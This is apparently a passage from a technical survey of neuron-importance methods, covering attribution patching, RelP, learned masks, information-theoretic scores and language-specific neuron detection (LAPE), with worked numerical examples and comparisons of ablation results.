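Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with real ablations in an image network and in a network that judges the sentiment of reviews. In the image network, they took the ten highest-scoring filters for each of 100 images, removed those filters one at a time, and measured the drop in the score of the predicted label. They report Pearson correlations, which compare the values themselves rather than their ranks:

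| Score | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The negative correlation for internal influence is an example of the sign problem in a real network. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute it to the missing change terms, one of which is mostly negative in the sentiment model.

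Gradient times activation agrees best with ablation, but the paper discounts this result. Removing one filter while keeping the others is much like computing a gradient with a large step, so the comparison favours a score built from the gradient at the same point.

Suppose two redundant neurons have activations y₁ and y₂, both equal to the input x, and the output is min(y₁ + y₂, 1). For x = 1, removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, so both ablation scores are 0. Gradient times activation is also 0 for both, which matches ablation exactly. Conductance gives each neuron 0.5, because both raise the output during the first half of the path. Somebody who wants to predict the effect of a single removal can therefore rely on the 0.92, but somebody who wants to know which neurons produced the output has reason to discount it, because single ablation also gets the redundant pair wrong.

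The correlations for the image network also cover only the ten filters, out of 5,484, that each method ranked highest, so they provide little evidence of how well the scores order the rest.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the scores without ablation. They used each score to choose a few filters and trained a simple classifier on them to tell five kinds of image apart. With five filters, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over four sets of labels, was 68.9% using conductance, 56.9% using gradient times activation, 48.5% using internal influence and 46.5% using activation. With 20 filters, conductance led gradient times activation by only 87.8% to 84.4%. A score does well on this test if it picks filters whose activations predict the label, so the test is closer to measuring a filter's information about the label than its effect on the network's output.

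Conductance takes longer to compute than simpler scores and isn't always more accurate. Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of the filter activations together in each of two layers of a digit-recognising network, and compared the resulting change in output with the sum of the scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance with ten steps and 255.3 for the gradient times the change in activation. Conductance took 564 seconds, while the gradient method took 14. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting this result elsewhere, because the gradient method fails when neurons saturate. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the baseline backward through the network by fixed rules, had an error of 145.7 and took 15 seconds. However, it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function if their internal structure differs.

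### Attribution patching

Work on language models mostly uses the first-order estimate with a different replacement value. Attribution patching runs the model on an original prompt and on a counterfactual prompt, and scores each neuron as

score = (activation on the counterfactual prompt − activation on the original prompt) × gradient on the original prompt

Attribution patching approximates counterfactual ablation with two forward passes and one backward pass. If the counterfactual activation is zero, the estimate is gradient times activation, apart from the sign. The method takes much less computation than conductance, but it uses the gradient at only one point, so the saturation problem returns.

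Attribution patching takes little compute, so it can be used for very large surveys. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* applies it to every MLP neuron in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The top 0.1% of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0% when they were in different domains. Actually removing one task's top neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks outside it. These ablations confirm that the chosen neurons matter, but they don't show whether the estimate missed other important neurons.

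*AtP* (2024) identifies two ways in which attribution patching can give an important component a score near zero. Attention can saturate, so that a small change has no effect although a large one would. A component can also have large positive and negative effects that cancel, leaving a small total that a slight error can outweigh. The paper proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly for the first problem and randomly dropping parts of the backward pass for the second.

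The estimate can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and measured effects for the connections between components. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were about twice as large on average. For one connection the paper examines closely, the effect grows quickly at first and then levels off as the activation moves towards its counterfactual value, so extending the initial slope in a straight line overestimates the effect.

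Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of these errors. For a single neuron, the largest term that the first-order estimate leaves out is

½ × M″(a) × δ²

where M″ measures how sharply the output curves as the activation changes. Suppose M(a) = 10a − a², and the ablation takes a from 2 to 0. The gradient at 2 is 6, so the estimate is −12. The true change is −16. The second derivative is −2, so the correction is ½ × (−2) × 4 = −4, which accounts for the whole error.

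Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the neuron rather than from the neuron's own nonlinearity. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In the example above, it is 4/12, or about 0.33. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang propose estimating every component without the correction first, then correcting only those with high reliability scores, since a correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. Splitting the change into several smaller steps improves the correction further, and using five steps reduced the error by up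 to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

A one-step correction would still fail on the saturation example. The output is flat around y = 2, so its slope and curvature are both zero, and only a method that also evaluates the output at lower values of y can detect the effect. Zhang and Wang assume smooth functions, which most language models use, but a smooth function can also be nearly flat over a long stretch.

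Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on any one prompt, the errors in the estimates for many neurons have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, measures a small sample of neurons exactly, drawn evenly from those with small, medium and large estimates. It then adds the median error in the sample to the estimate for every neuron it hasn't measured. It uses the rest of the budget to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly.

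With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates. It improves the values more than the ranking, because adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate leaves those neurons in the same order unless the researcher ranks them by absolute value.

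### RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, changes the backward pass itself. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back to its inputs. The coefficient is the gradient of a simplified model in which several quantities stay fixed at their values for the current prompt:

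- The divisor in each normalisation step stays fixed, so normalisation becomes multiplication by a constant.
- A smooth nonlinearity of the form x × Φ(x) becomes x multiplied by a fixed number, Φ(x).
- The attention weights, which determine how much each token draws from the others, stay fixed.
- Where the model multiplies two signals, each gets half of the usual gradient.

The rule for nonlinearities replaces the local slope with the ratio of output to input. In the saturation example, this ratio is 1/2 at y = 2, and multiplying it by the activation correctly gives 2 × 1/2 = 1 without integrating along a path. But the rule is exact only when the replacement value is zero. If the replacement value were 1.5, the output would stay at 1, whereas the rule would give a change of −0.25.

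The halving prevents double counting in the gated neurons of recent models. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 4, gradient times activation assigns the full 12 to each factor, for a total of 24. Halving assigns 6 to each, so the total is the correct 12.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gap was widest for MLP outputs and for the running total between layers. The researchers summed the scores across each vector's coordinates before comparing them, so the figures describe whole MLP outputs, and the correlation for single neurons could differ.

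### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single neurons in the same study that found circuits of MLP activations to be about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a benchmark on subject-verb agreement. Each item pairs a sentence opening with a counterfactual that changes whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parents" (which calls for "are") and "The parent" (which calls for "is"). The benchmark has four templates, ranging from simple openings like these to ones with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they computed scores on 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. The output was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

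A circuit of size k consists of the k units with the highest scores. Two measures show how good the circuit is. Let m(all) be the average logit difference in the intact model and m(none) the average logit difference when every unit is set to its average activation.

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(all except the circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

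"Circuit only" means that every unit outside the circuit is at its average, and "all except the circuit" means the reverse. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, rather confusingly, a completeness of 0, since nothing should remain once the circuit is gone. For example, let m(all) be 5 and m(none) be 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, completeness is 0.1. (The property that conductances add up to the change in output is also known as completeness, but it is a separate idea.)

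Faithfulness and completeness are both necessary because neurons can be redundant. If two neurons do the same thing and the circuit contains only one of them, the circuit alone performs as well as the full model, so its faithfulness is 1. The model also performs just as well without the circuit, because the duplicate neuron is still there. Completeness is therefore also 1, which is the worst score possible unless removing the circuit improves the model.

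Arora and colleagues first scored the units with integrated gradients on activations. This method keeps the prompt fixed and moves a neuron's activation in steps from its counterfactual value to its original value. It then averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. If the neuron moved alone in very small steps, the result would exactly equal the effect of patching it, because adding up a function's slope gives its total change. Moving each neuron alone would require separate runs for every neuron. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients takes roughly 25 days of GPU time per task for models with at least 8 billion parameters, whereas Arora and colleagues used only ten backward passes.

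RelP needed one backward pass and did better in almost every setting. Circuits of MLP activations reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. This is a tiny fraction of the total, since the model has 458,752 MLP neurons and the researchers count each one separately at every token. The circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features, which come from a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. Many researchers had turned to such features because they assumed neurons were too entangled to study directly.

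The advantage of MLP activations over MLP outputs also held in two Gemma-2 models, and in Llama when the researchers replaced the counterfactual prompts with a zero baseline. The distribution of scores may explain why the circuits are so small. A few MLP activations score much higher than the rest, so a short list covers most of the effect. The high-scoring activations are also spread over many layers, whereas the high-scoring coordinates of the MLP outputs cluster in the last two layers.

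In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They scored neurons by their contribution to the five highest logits, kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, and excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They then hand-picked 23 of these neurons whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: the idea of a capital, the idea of a state, Dallas, Texas, producing the name of a capital, and producing "Austin".

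To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each one by a constant between −4 and 4. Every group except the one for the idea of a state, five of the six, changed the model's top answer in the expected direction. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23, from the group for producing the name of a capital, switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

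The experiment supports the idea that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. It is weaker evidence that the 257 neurons form an understandable circuit, because the researchers selected 23 of them for having clear descriptions and left the other 234 unexplained.

### Learning the ranking

Importance can also be estimated by training a mask instead of applying a fixed formula. Each unit gets a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the unit keeps its normal activation, at 0 it takes its counterfactual activation, and in between it takes a weighted average of the two. With the model's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts the mask values to preserve the model's behaviour with as few active units as possible. Earlier methods had to train a new mask for every circuit size, and they were sensitive to the penalty that kept the circuit small.

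Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn one ranking for all sizes. Every unit starts with a score of zero, and each training step does the following:

1. Draw a random budget k, the number of units to keep.
2. Add the same constant c to every score and pass each sum through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Choose c so that the resulting mask values add up to k.
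3. Run the model with these masks and measure how well it preserves the original answer.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent.

If three units have scores of 2, 0 and −2 and the budget is 1.5, the constant c is 0 and the mask values are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. A smaller budget makes c negative and lowers all three values but leaves their order unchanged. The circuit for any budget therefore contains the circuits for all smaller budgets, which is why the method is named after nested Russian dolls.

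Arora, Acharya and colleagues proved that after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores match a weighted form of integrated gradients with the average subtracted, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of units grows. Later steps differ because they compute gradients when the masks already give some units more weight than others, so a unit's score can depend on which others are present.

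The main results come from the MIB benchmark, which measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and takes the area under the curve. A random order scores about 0.25. The area can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. These are the average validation scores when the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks:

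| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.30 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 |

RelP, which did very well on neurons for subject-verb agreement, falls well behind integrated gradients here, possibly because it holds attention weights fixed and so ignores how a component affects where later layers attend. AttnLRP uses similar rules but also passes credit through the attention weights. The methods' rankings differ mainly for the MLP blocks and are much closer for attention heads.

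Exactly patching one unit at a time did worse than integrated gradients on the benchmark's test set. Matryoshka attribution, which learns its ranking, beat integrated gradients by 0.77 on average and exact patching by 0.92. Even a perfect estimate of every single-removal effect would therefore not give the best circuit, probably because single removals miss units that can compensate for one another. Matryoshka attribution has an advantage in this comparison because its training objective is close to what the benchmark measures.

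The smallest units in the study are single MLP neurons and autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B, counted separately at each token. Matryoshka attribution had the largest area under the faithfulness curve for these units as well. That area mostly reflects large circuits, so the researchers added a measure called compactness, which gives more weight to small ones. Matryoshka attribution scored higher on compactness than integrated gradients for some types of unit and slightly lower for others. Single neurons also required more careful tuning, because the learned ranking scored lower on compactness than integrated gradients when trained with the default settings of Adam, a standard training algorithm.

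## Scoring neurons by the information they carry

Ablation and gradients both measure a neuron's effect on the network's output. Information scores instead measure how much a neuron's activation narrows down the correct label. One ordinary run over a labelled dataset provides the activations needed to score every neuron, without ablations or a backward pass. However, a neuron can score highly without affecting the output. The cat-and-dog neuron, for example, reveals the label perfectly, but no later layer uses it.

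Amjad and colleagues proposed three such scores for image classifiers, using entropy, mutual information and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. They tested these scores with cumulative ablation.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. A one-in-ten outcome carries 3.32 bits and a nine-in-ten outcome carries 0.152. The entropy of a variable T is the average over its outcomes:

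H(T) = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t)

Suppose a neuron is either active or silent, and is active on one image in ten. Its entropy is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits. A neuron active on half the images has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and a neuron always active has an entropy of 0.

Engineers had already used entropy for pruning, because a neuron whose output never varies can't help tell images apart. But a neuron with high entropy isn't necessarily useful, because its output might vary with pen stroke thickness, which has little to do with which digit somebody wrote.

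Mutual information subtracts the variation that is unrelated to the label Y:

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y)

H(T|Y) is the neuron's entropy within each class, averaged over the classes and weighted by class frequency. If the neuron gives the same output for all images within each class, H(T|Y) is 0 and all of the neuron's entropy is information about the label. If its output varies as much within each class as it does overall, the mutual information is 0.

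Mutual information is the same with T and Y swapped, so it is also the average amount by which the neuron's output reduces uncertainty about the label. With ten equally frequent classes, that uncertainty is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and a neuron with two possible outputs can remove at most 1 bit of it.

KL divergence measures how much one distribution, P, differs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log₂ (P(t) / Q(t))

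It is the average extra surprise, in bits, of somebody who expects Q when the truth is P. It is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a neuron is active on 10% of all images but on every image of a 3. Somebody who expects 10% and sees only 3s is surprised by 3.32 bits each time, while somebody who expects 100% isn't surprised at all, so the divergence is 3.32. (The order matters. With P and Q swapped, the divergence is infinite, because the neuron is silent on most images and the 3s alone suggest that this can't happen.)

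KL selectivity applies this to every class and keeps the largest value:

KL selectivity = max over classes y of D(P(T | Y = y) ‖ P(T))

It is high if there is at least one class for which the neuron behaves very differently from usual.

### Estimating the scores

The formulas require probabilities, which Amjad and colleagues estimated by counting. They ran each trained network on images held out of training, 12,000 for handwritten digits and 10,000 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They reduced each activation to a single bit that recorded whether the neuron was active, meaning above 0 for a ReLU neuron and above 0.5 for a sigmoid neuron. They counted how often each combination of bit and label occurred and divided by the number of images. This is called the plug-in estimate because the observed frequencies are plugged into the formulas in place of the true probabilities.

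Here are invented counts for one neuron and 12,000 digits, with 1,200 of each:

| | Active | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Images of a 7 | 900 | 300 |
| Images of each other digit | 100 | 1,100 |
| All images | 1,800 | 10,200 |

The neuron is active on 15% of all images, which gives an entropy of 0.610 bits. Its entropy is 0.811 bits among the 7s and 0.414 bits among each of the other digits, for a weighted average of 0.454 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.610 − 0.454 = 0.156 bits. The divergence is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.15) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.85) = 1.30 bits for the 7s and only 0.03 bits for each of the other digits, so KL selectivity is 1.30 bits.

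### Three neurons in three orders

The scores can disagree even when the counts contain no error. Take ten equally frequent classes and three neurons:

- Neuron A is active on every image of one class and silent on all others.
- Neuron B is active on every image of five classes and silent on the other five.
- Neuron C is active on half of the images in every class.

| Neuron | Entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
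|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.469 | 0.469 | 3.32 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy ranks the very informative neuron B equal to the useless neuron C, and ranks A last. Mutual information ranks B first, because B rules out half of the classes on every image, whereas A usually rules out only one. KL selectivity ranks A first, because when A is active, the image's class is certain.

KL selectivity can never be lower than mutual information. Mutual information equals the average of the divergences for the individual classes, weighted by how frequent the classes are:

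I(T; Y) = Σ P(y) × D(P(T | Y = y) ‖ P(T))

For neuron A, one class has a divergence of 3.32 and nine have a divergence of 0.152, so the average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469. KL selectivity is the largest of the same numbers, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The two scores are equal when every class has the same divergence, as with B and C. (The paper's lemma allows equality only when both scores are 0, but neuron B is a counterexample. It is true that one score is 0 exactly when the other is.)

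The gap widens as the number of classes grows. A neuron that perfectly detects one class out of 1,000 has a mutual information of only 0.011 bits, while its KL selectivity is 9.97. Amjad and colleagues added KL selectivity because deep layers often contain neurons that single out one class, and mutual information scores these neurons low. But KL selectivity doesn't show which class a neuron detects. If one digit is especially easy to recognise, every neuron in a layer may get its KL selectivity from that digit, and the ranking then won't show which neurons separate the other nine.

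Their appendix describes a compromise called labelled mutual information. It measures how much information a neuron carries about whether an image belongs to a given class, and takes the highest value across classes. A scores 0.469 bits and B scores 0.108, so the measure ranks class detectors higher, as KL selectivity does. Unlike KL selectivity, it decreases as classes become rarer.

### Bins and sample size

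Using a single threshold at 0 discards all information about how strongly a neuron responds. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an activation of 4.9 for every cat and 5.1 for every dog. Its activation is always above 0, so all three scores are 0, although a threshold of 5 would separate cats from dogs perfectly.

Amjad and colleagues repeated their one-bit analysis with more bins. They inferred from the nearly identical cumulative ablation curves that rankings within a layer barely changed, but the curves would also be similar if the finer bins only swapped neurons of similar importance. More bins did reveal a difference between layers. In sigmoid networks trained on pictures of clothing, KL selectivity was higher in the second hidden layer than in the first with two or three bits, but not with one.

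For ReLU neurons, 0 is also less arbitrary than most thresholds. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) starts from the fact that a ReLU neuron follows one linear rule below 0 and another above it. The pattern of active and silent neurons therefore divides the inputs into regions, and within each region the whole network is a single linear function plus a constant. A threshold at 0 follows the boundaries between these regions.

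More bins also require more data. If a neuron is unrelated to the label, its active images will still, by chance, include slightly more of some classes than of others. The plug-in estimate counts this as information, so it is too high on average. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the approximate size of the error for r bins, s classes and n samples:

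bias = (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n)

The result is in nats, which use natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. With 2 bins, 10 classes and 12,000 images, the bias is about 0.0005 bits, which is negligible. It rises to 0.065 bits if there are only 100 images, or to 0.054 bits if there are still 12,000 images but 100 bins. Simulations in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* also show that the bias shrinks as samples are added and grows with the number of bins.

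The formula gives the same bias for every neuron with the same number of bins, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. The correction matters more for deciding whether a small score differs from 0, or for comparing scores from datasets of different sizes.

The sampling problem is much worse for whole layers. A layer of 100 neurons with one bit each has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, so almost every image produces its own pattern. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, conclude that 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the joint entropy of about ten binary neurons. With many more neurons, the estimate levels off at log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, whatever the true value. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* points out that once nearly every sample has its own pattern, the estimated information about the label approaches the entropy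 of the labels, even if the network has learned nothing. Standard bias corrections don't fix this. Scores for single neurons avoid the problem, and Geiger, Amjad and Liu, in *Understanding Neural Networks with Information Theory*, give this as a reason to study neurons one at a time. But such scores miss any information that neurons carry only jointly.

### The information bottleneck dispute

Activations that can take any value pose a deeper problem, which emerged in a dispute about whole layers. The information bottleneck theory holds that a good layer keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards the rest of the input. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby put activations into bins, estimated each layer's mutual information with the input during training, and reported that this information fell over a long phase. They called the fall compression and linked it to how well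 networks handle new data.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the true mutual information with the input could not have fallen. The networks were deterministic, and their nonlinearity, unlike ReLU, never maps two different totals to the same activation. Different inputs therefore almost always produce different activations, even if the difference is tiny, so the mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for a finite dataset. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves flattened out at the dataset's entropy, which was 12 bits for 4,096 inputs.

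The binned curves did measure a real change in the layer's activations. Images of the same class moved closer together during training, so more of them fell into the same bin. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that a layer's mutual information with the label is also constant in such networks.

The same argument applies to a single neuron. If a sigmoid neuron has a slightly different activation for each of 12,000 digit images, the exact activation identifies the image and therefore its label. Every such neuron would score the full 3.32 bits. The scores differ between neurons only because the bins are coarse. A one-bit score therefore measures how much a threshold on the neuron reveals about the label, and it should be reported with that threshold.

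Nothnagel and Geiger avoided the problem by training 375 networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1, which makes the mutual information finite, and by measuring only layers small enough for their data. Compression was common but didn't consistently coincide with better accuracy on new data.

### Changing the labels

The scores also depend on which labels the researcher chooses. Suppose the ten classes are digits, neuron A detects the 3s, and neuron B is active on all five even digits. If the label is changed to whether the digit is odd or even, B still has a mutual information of 1 bit. A drops from 0.469 to 0.108, because the digit is almost as likely to be odd as even when A is silent. A's KL selectivity also drops, from 3.32 to 0.152, so B now ranks first on that score too, although neither neuron's behaviour has changed. Neuron C, which was useless for recognising digits, might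 carry a full bit about who wrote them.

### Neurons for particular languages

Researchers have used the same idea to look for neurons that serve a particular language in multilingual language models, with the language of the text as the label. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which many later studies adopted.

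For each neuron, let pₖ be the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above 0. Divide each pₖ by the sum over all languages to get p′ₖ, so that the values add up to 1. Then

LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

Low values mark language-specific neurons. Low rather than high entropy is of interest here because the distribution is over languages, not over the neuron's outputs. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and on 5% of the tokens in each of six other languages. These rates add up to 0.9, so p′ is 0.667 for French and 0.056 for each of the others, and LAPE is 1.78 bits. A neuron equally active in all seven languages would have a LAPE of 2.81 bits.

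Dividing by the sum removes the overall rate of activity. A neuron active on 1% of French tokens and 0.083% of the others has the same LAPE as the neuron above, although it almost never fires. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and required each to have a probability of activation, in at least one language, higher than 95% of all the activation probabilities measured. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, each had to be active on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens.

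Since each language contributed 100 million tokens, p′ₖ is also the probability that a token comes from language k, given that the neuron is active on it. A low LAPE therefore means that the language of a token is nearly certain if the neuron is active on it. The score doesn't count the information given by the neuron being inactive. In the ten-class example, the formula gives 0 bits for neuron A, 2.32 for B and 3.32 for C, the same order as KL selectivity. But a mirror image of A, active on every class except one, gets 3.17 bits and appears almost as unspecific as C, although its mutual information and KL selectivity are identical to A's.

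### The deactivation test

Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons among the 2.29 million in the largest LLaMA-2. English had 836, and each of the other six languages had about 5,000 to 6,000, with some neurons counted for more than one language. They suggest that English needs fewer because it dominates the training data. Most of the language-specific neurons were near the two ends of the network. The second layer had around 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each.

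To test the neurons, they set each language's group to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Perplexity rose mainly for the language whose neurons were set to zero. When they computed the entropy from average activations instead of activation probabilities, the increase spread to other languages.

They also asked the 70-billion-parameter model open-ended questions in several languages and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10:

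| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But removing the Spanish neurons damaged French answers almost as much as removing the French ones did, so these neurons are less specific to one language than their name suggests. Chinese and Japanese also share about a quarter of their neurons, possibly because the two languages share written characters.

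Activating the neurons had the opposite effect. LLaMA-2 often answers in English when asked a question in another language. When Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text, the model answered 99% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian, up from 40%.

*Language Arithmetics* (2025) later changed the cut-off, selecting between 1% and 5% of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applies LAPE to autoencoder features instead of neurons. It also notes that the original method counts a neuron shared by several languages as specific to each of them if its LAPE is low enough.

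### Language or script

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's LAPE depends on which languages are compared. A neuron that is active on both Spanish and Portuguese looks specific to Spanish if Portuguese isn't included.

The label can also hide what the neuron responds to, because Hindi text differs from English text in script as well as in vocabulary and grammar. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of script by rewriting the same sentences in Latin letters and running LAPE again. They measured the overlap between the two sets of neurons as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. In Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap was typically below 0.3 for languages with a non-Latin script. The overlap between the neurons for the rewritten text and those for English was near 0.

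Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the selected neurons much less. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap was often above 0.7. Neurons that LAPE labels as Hindi therefore seem to respond mostly to the written form of the text and much less to its word order.

### Activations below zero

LAPE counts a neuron as inactive whenever its activation is 0 or below. That suits ReLU, but the smooth nonlinearity in Llama also produces small negative values, and these can differ between languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the full range of activations. For each neuron and each pair of languages, it measures how much the two activation distributions overlap, from 0 (no common values) to 1 (identical). It selects neurons whose activations for one language, or a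 small group of languages, overlap very little with those for the rest.

Between 63% and 72% of the neurons that this method finds for English have a negative average activation on English text, so a rule based on positive activations can't detect them. They resemble the mirror image of neuron A. Moving their activations to their average for other languages switched the output from English to the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 1% for the English neurons that LAPE selects. The LAPE neurons worked better for switching into English, succeeding 97% of the time compared with 71%.

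In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of the selected neurons with their average over the other languages did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as doing the same to LAPE neurons. The study also moved random neurons equally far, relative to their normal variation, to check whether the test favours the new method because it picks neurons whose averages are far apart and the test moves them by that distance. This did about 1% as much damage.

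The threshold causes another difficulty in gated neurons because LAPE applies it to the value before it is multiplied by the second sum. That value is positive about 25% of the time, with clear differences between languages. The product, which the rest of the model receives, is positive about half the time in every language, so counting positive products reveals little. The study measures selectivity as the damage to the target languages divided by the average damage to the others. Choosing neurons by their products, while intervening at the same place as before, reduced selectivity in Llama-3.1-8B from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE and from 273.7 to 193.9 for the method that compares distributions.

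### Whether the model needs these neurons

A neuron can signal a language reliably without being necessary for tasks in that language. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) set LAPE neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 and tested how well the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Perplexity rose sharply, but accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.8% in Vietnamese and from 70.0% to 68.5% in Urdu. They conclude that zeroing the neurons does little harm to task performance. Their results on answering questions about a text fit this conclusion less well, because the share of exactly correct answers fell from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese.

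They mainly wanted to improve the model in languages where it is weak. Changing the neurons' activations did not consistently help, and training only these neurons worked no better than training random ones. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses LAPE to choose which neurons to train, but its purpose is to adapt a model to a language while changing few other parameters.

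Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, instead selected neurons by their contribution to the output, which they computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. They chose neurons whose contributions in one language included unusually extreme values. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they then set to zero equal numbers of neurons chosen by LAPE and by relevance. On a Vietnamese reading test where guessing gives 25%, the intact model scored 37.2%. It scored 38.3% without the Vietnamese neurons chosen by LAPE and 22.3% without those chosen by relevance.

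The relevance method found neurons that are important to the model but not specific to Vietnamese, since removing them also lowered the score on an English test from 45.8% to 35.2%. The method did poorly on Chinese. Removing the Chinese neurons it picked lowered the score on a Chinese exam from 34.7% to 33.1%, which is less than removing the same number of random neurons, which lowered it to 31.7%. Removing the ones LAPE picked lowered it to 34.1%.

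## Testing information scores against ablation

Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that removing the neurons most specific to one class hurt a network no more than removing other neurons. This started a dispute, because one would expect a network to do worse without a neuron whose activation is highly informative about the correct label. The answer depends largely on what counts as damage and which neurons one compares.

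### Selective neurons that hardly matter

Morcos and colleagues adapted a measure from neuroscience. They compute a neuron's average activation on each class, then compare the highest of these averages (μ₁) with the neuron's average over all the other classes (μ₂):

selectivity index = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A neuron with an average activation of 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 if the averages are the same for every class, and 1 if the neuron responds to a single class. In the earlier ten-class example, neuron A, which detects one class, gets 1. Neuron B, which is active on five classes, gets 0.38, and the uninformative neuron C gets 0. KL selectivity puts the three neurons in the same order.

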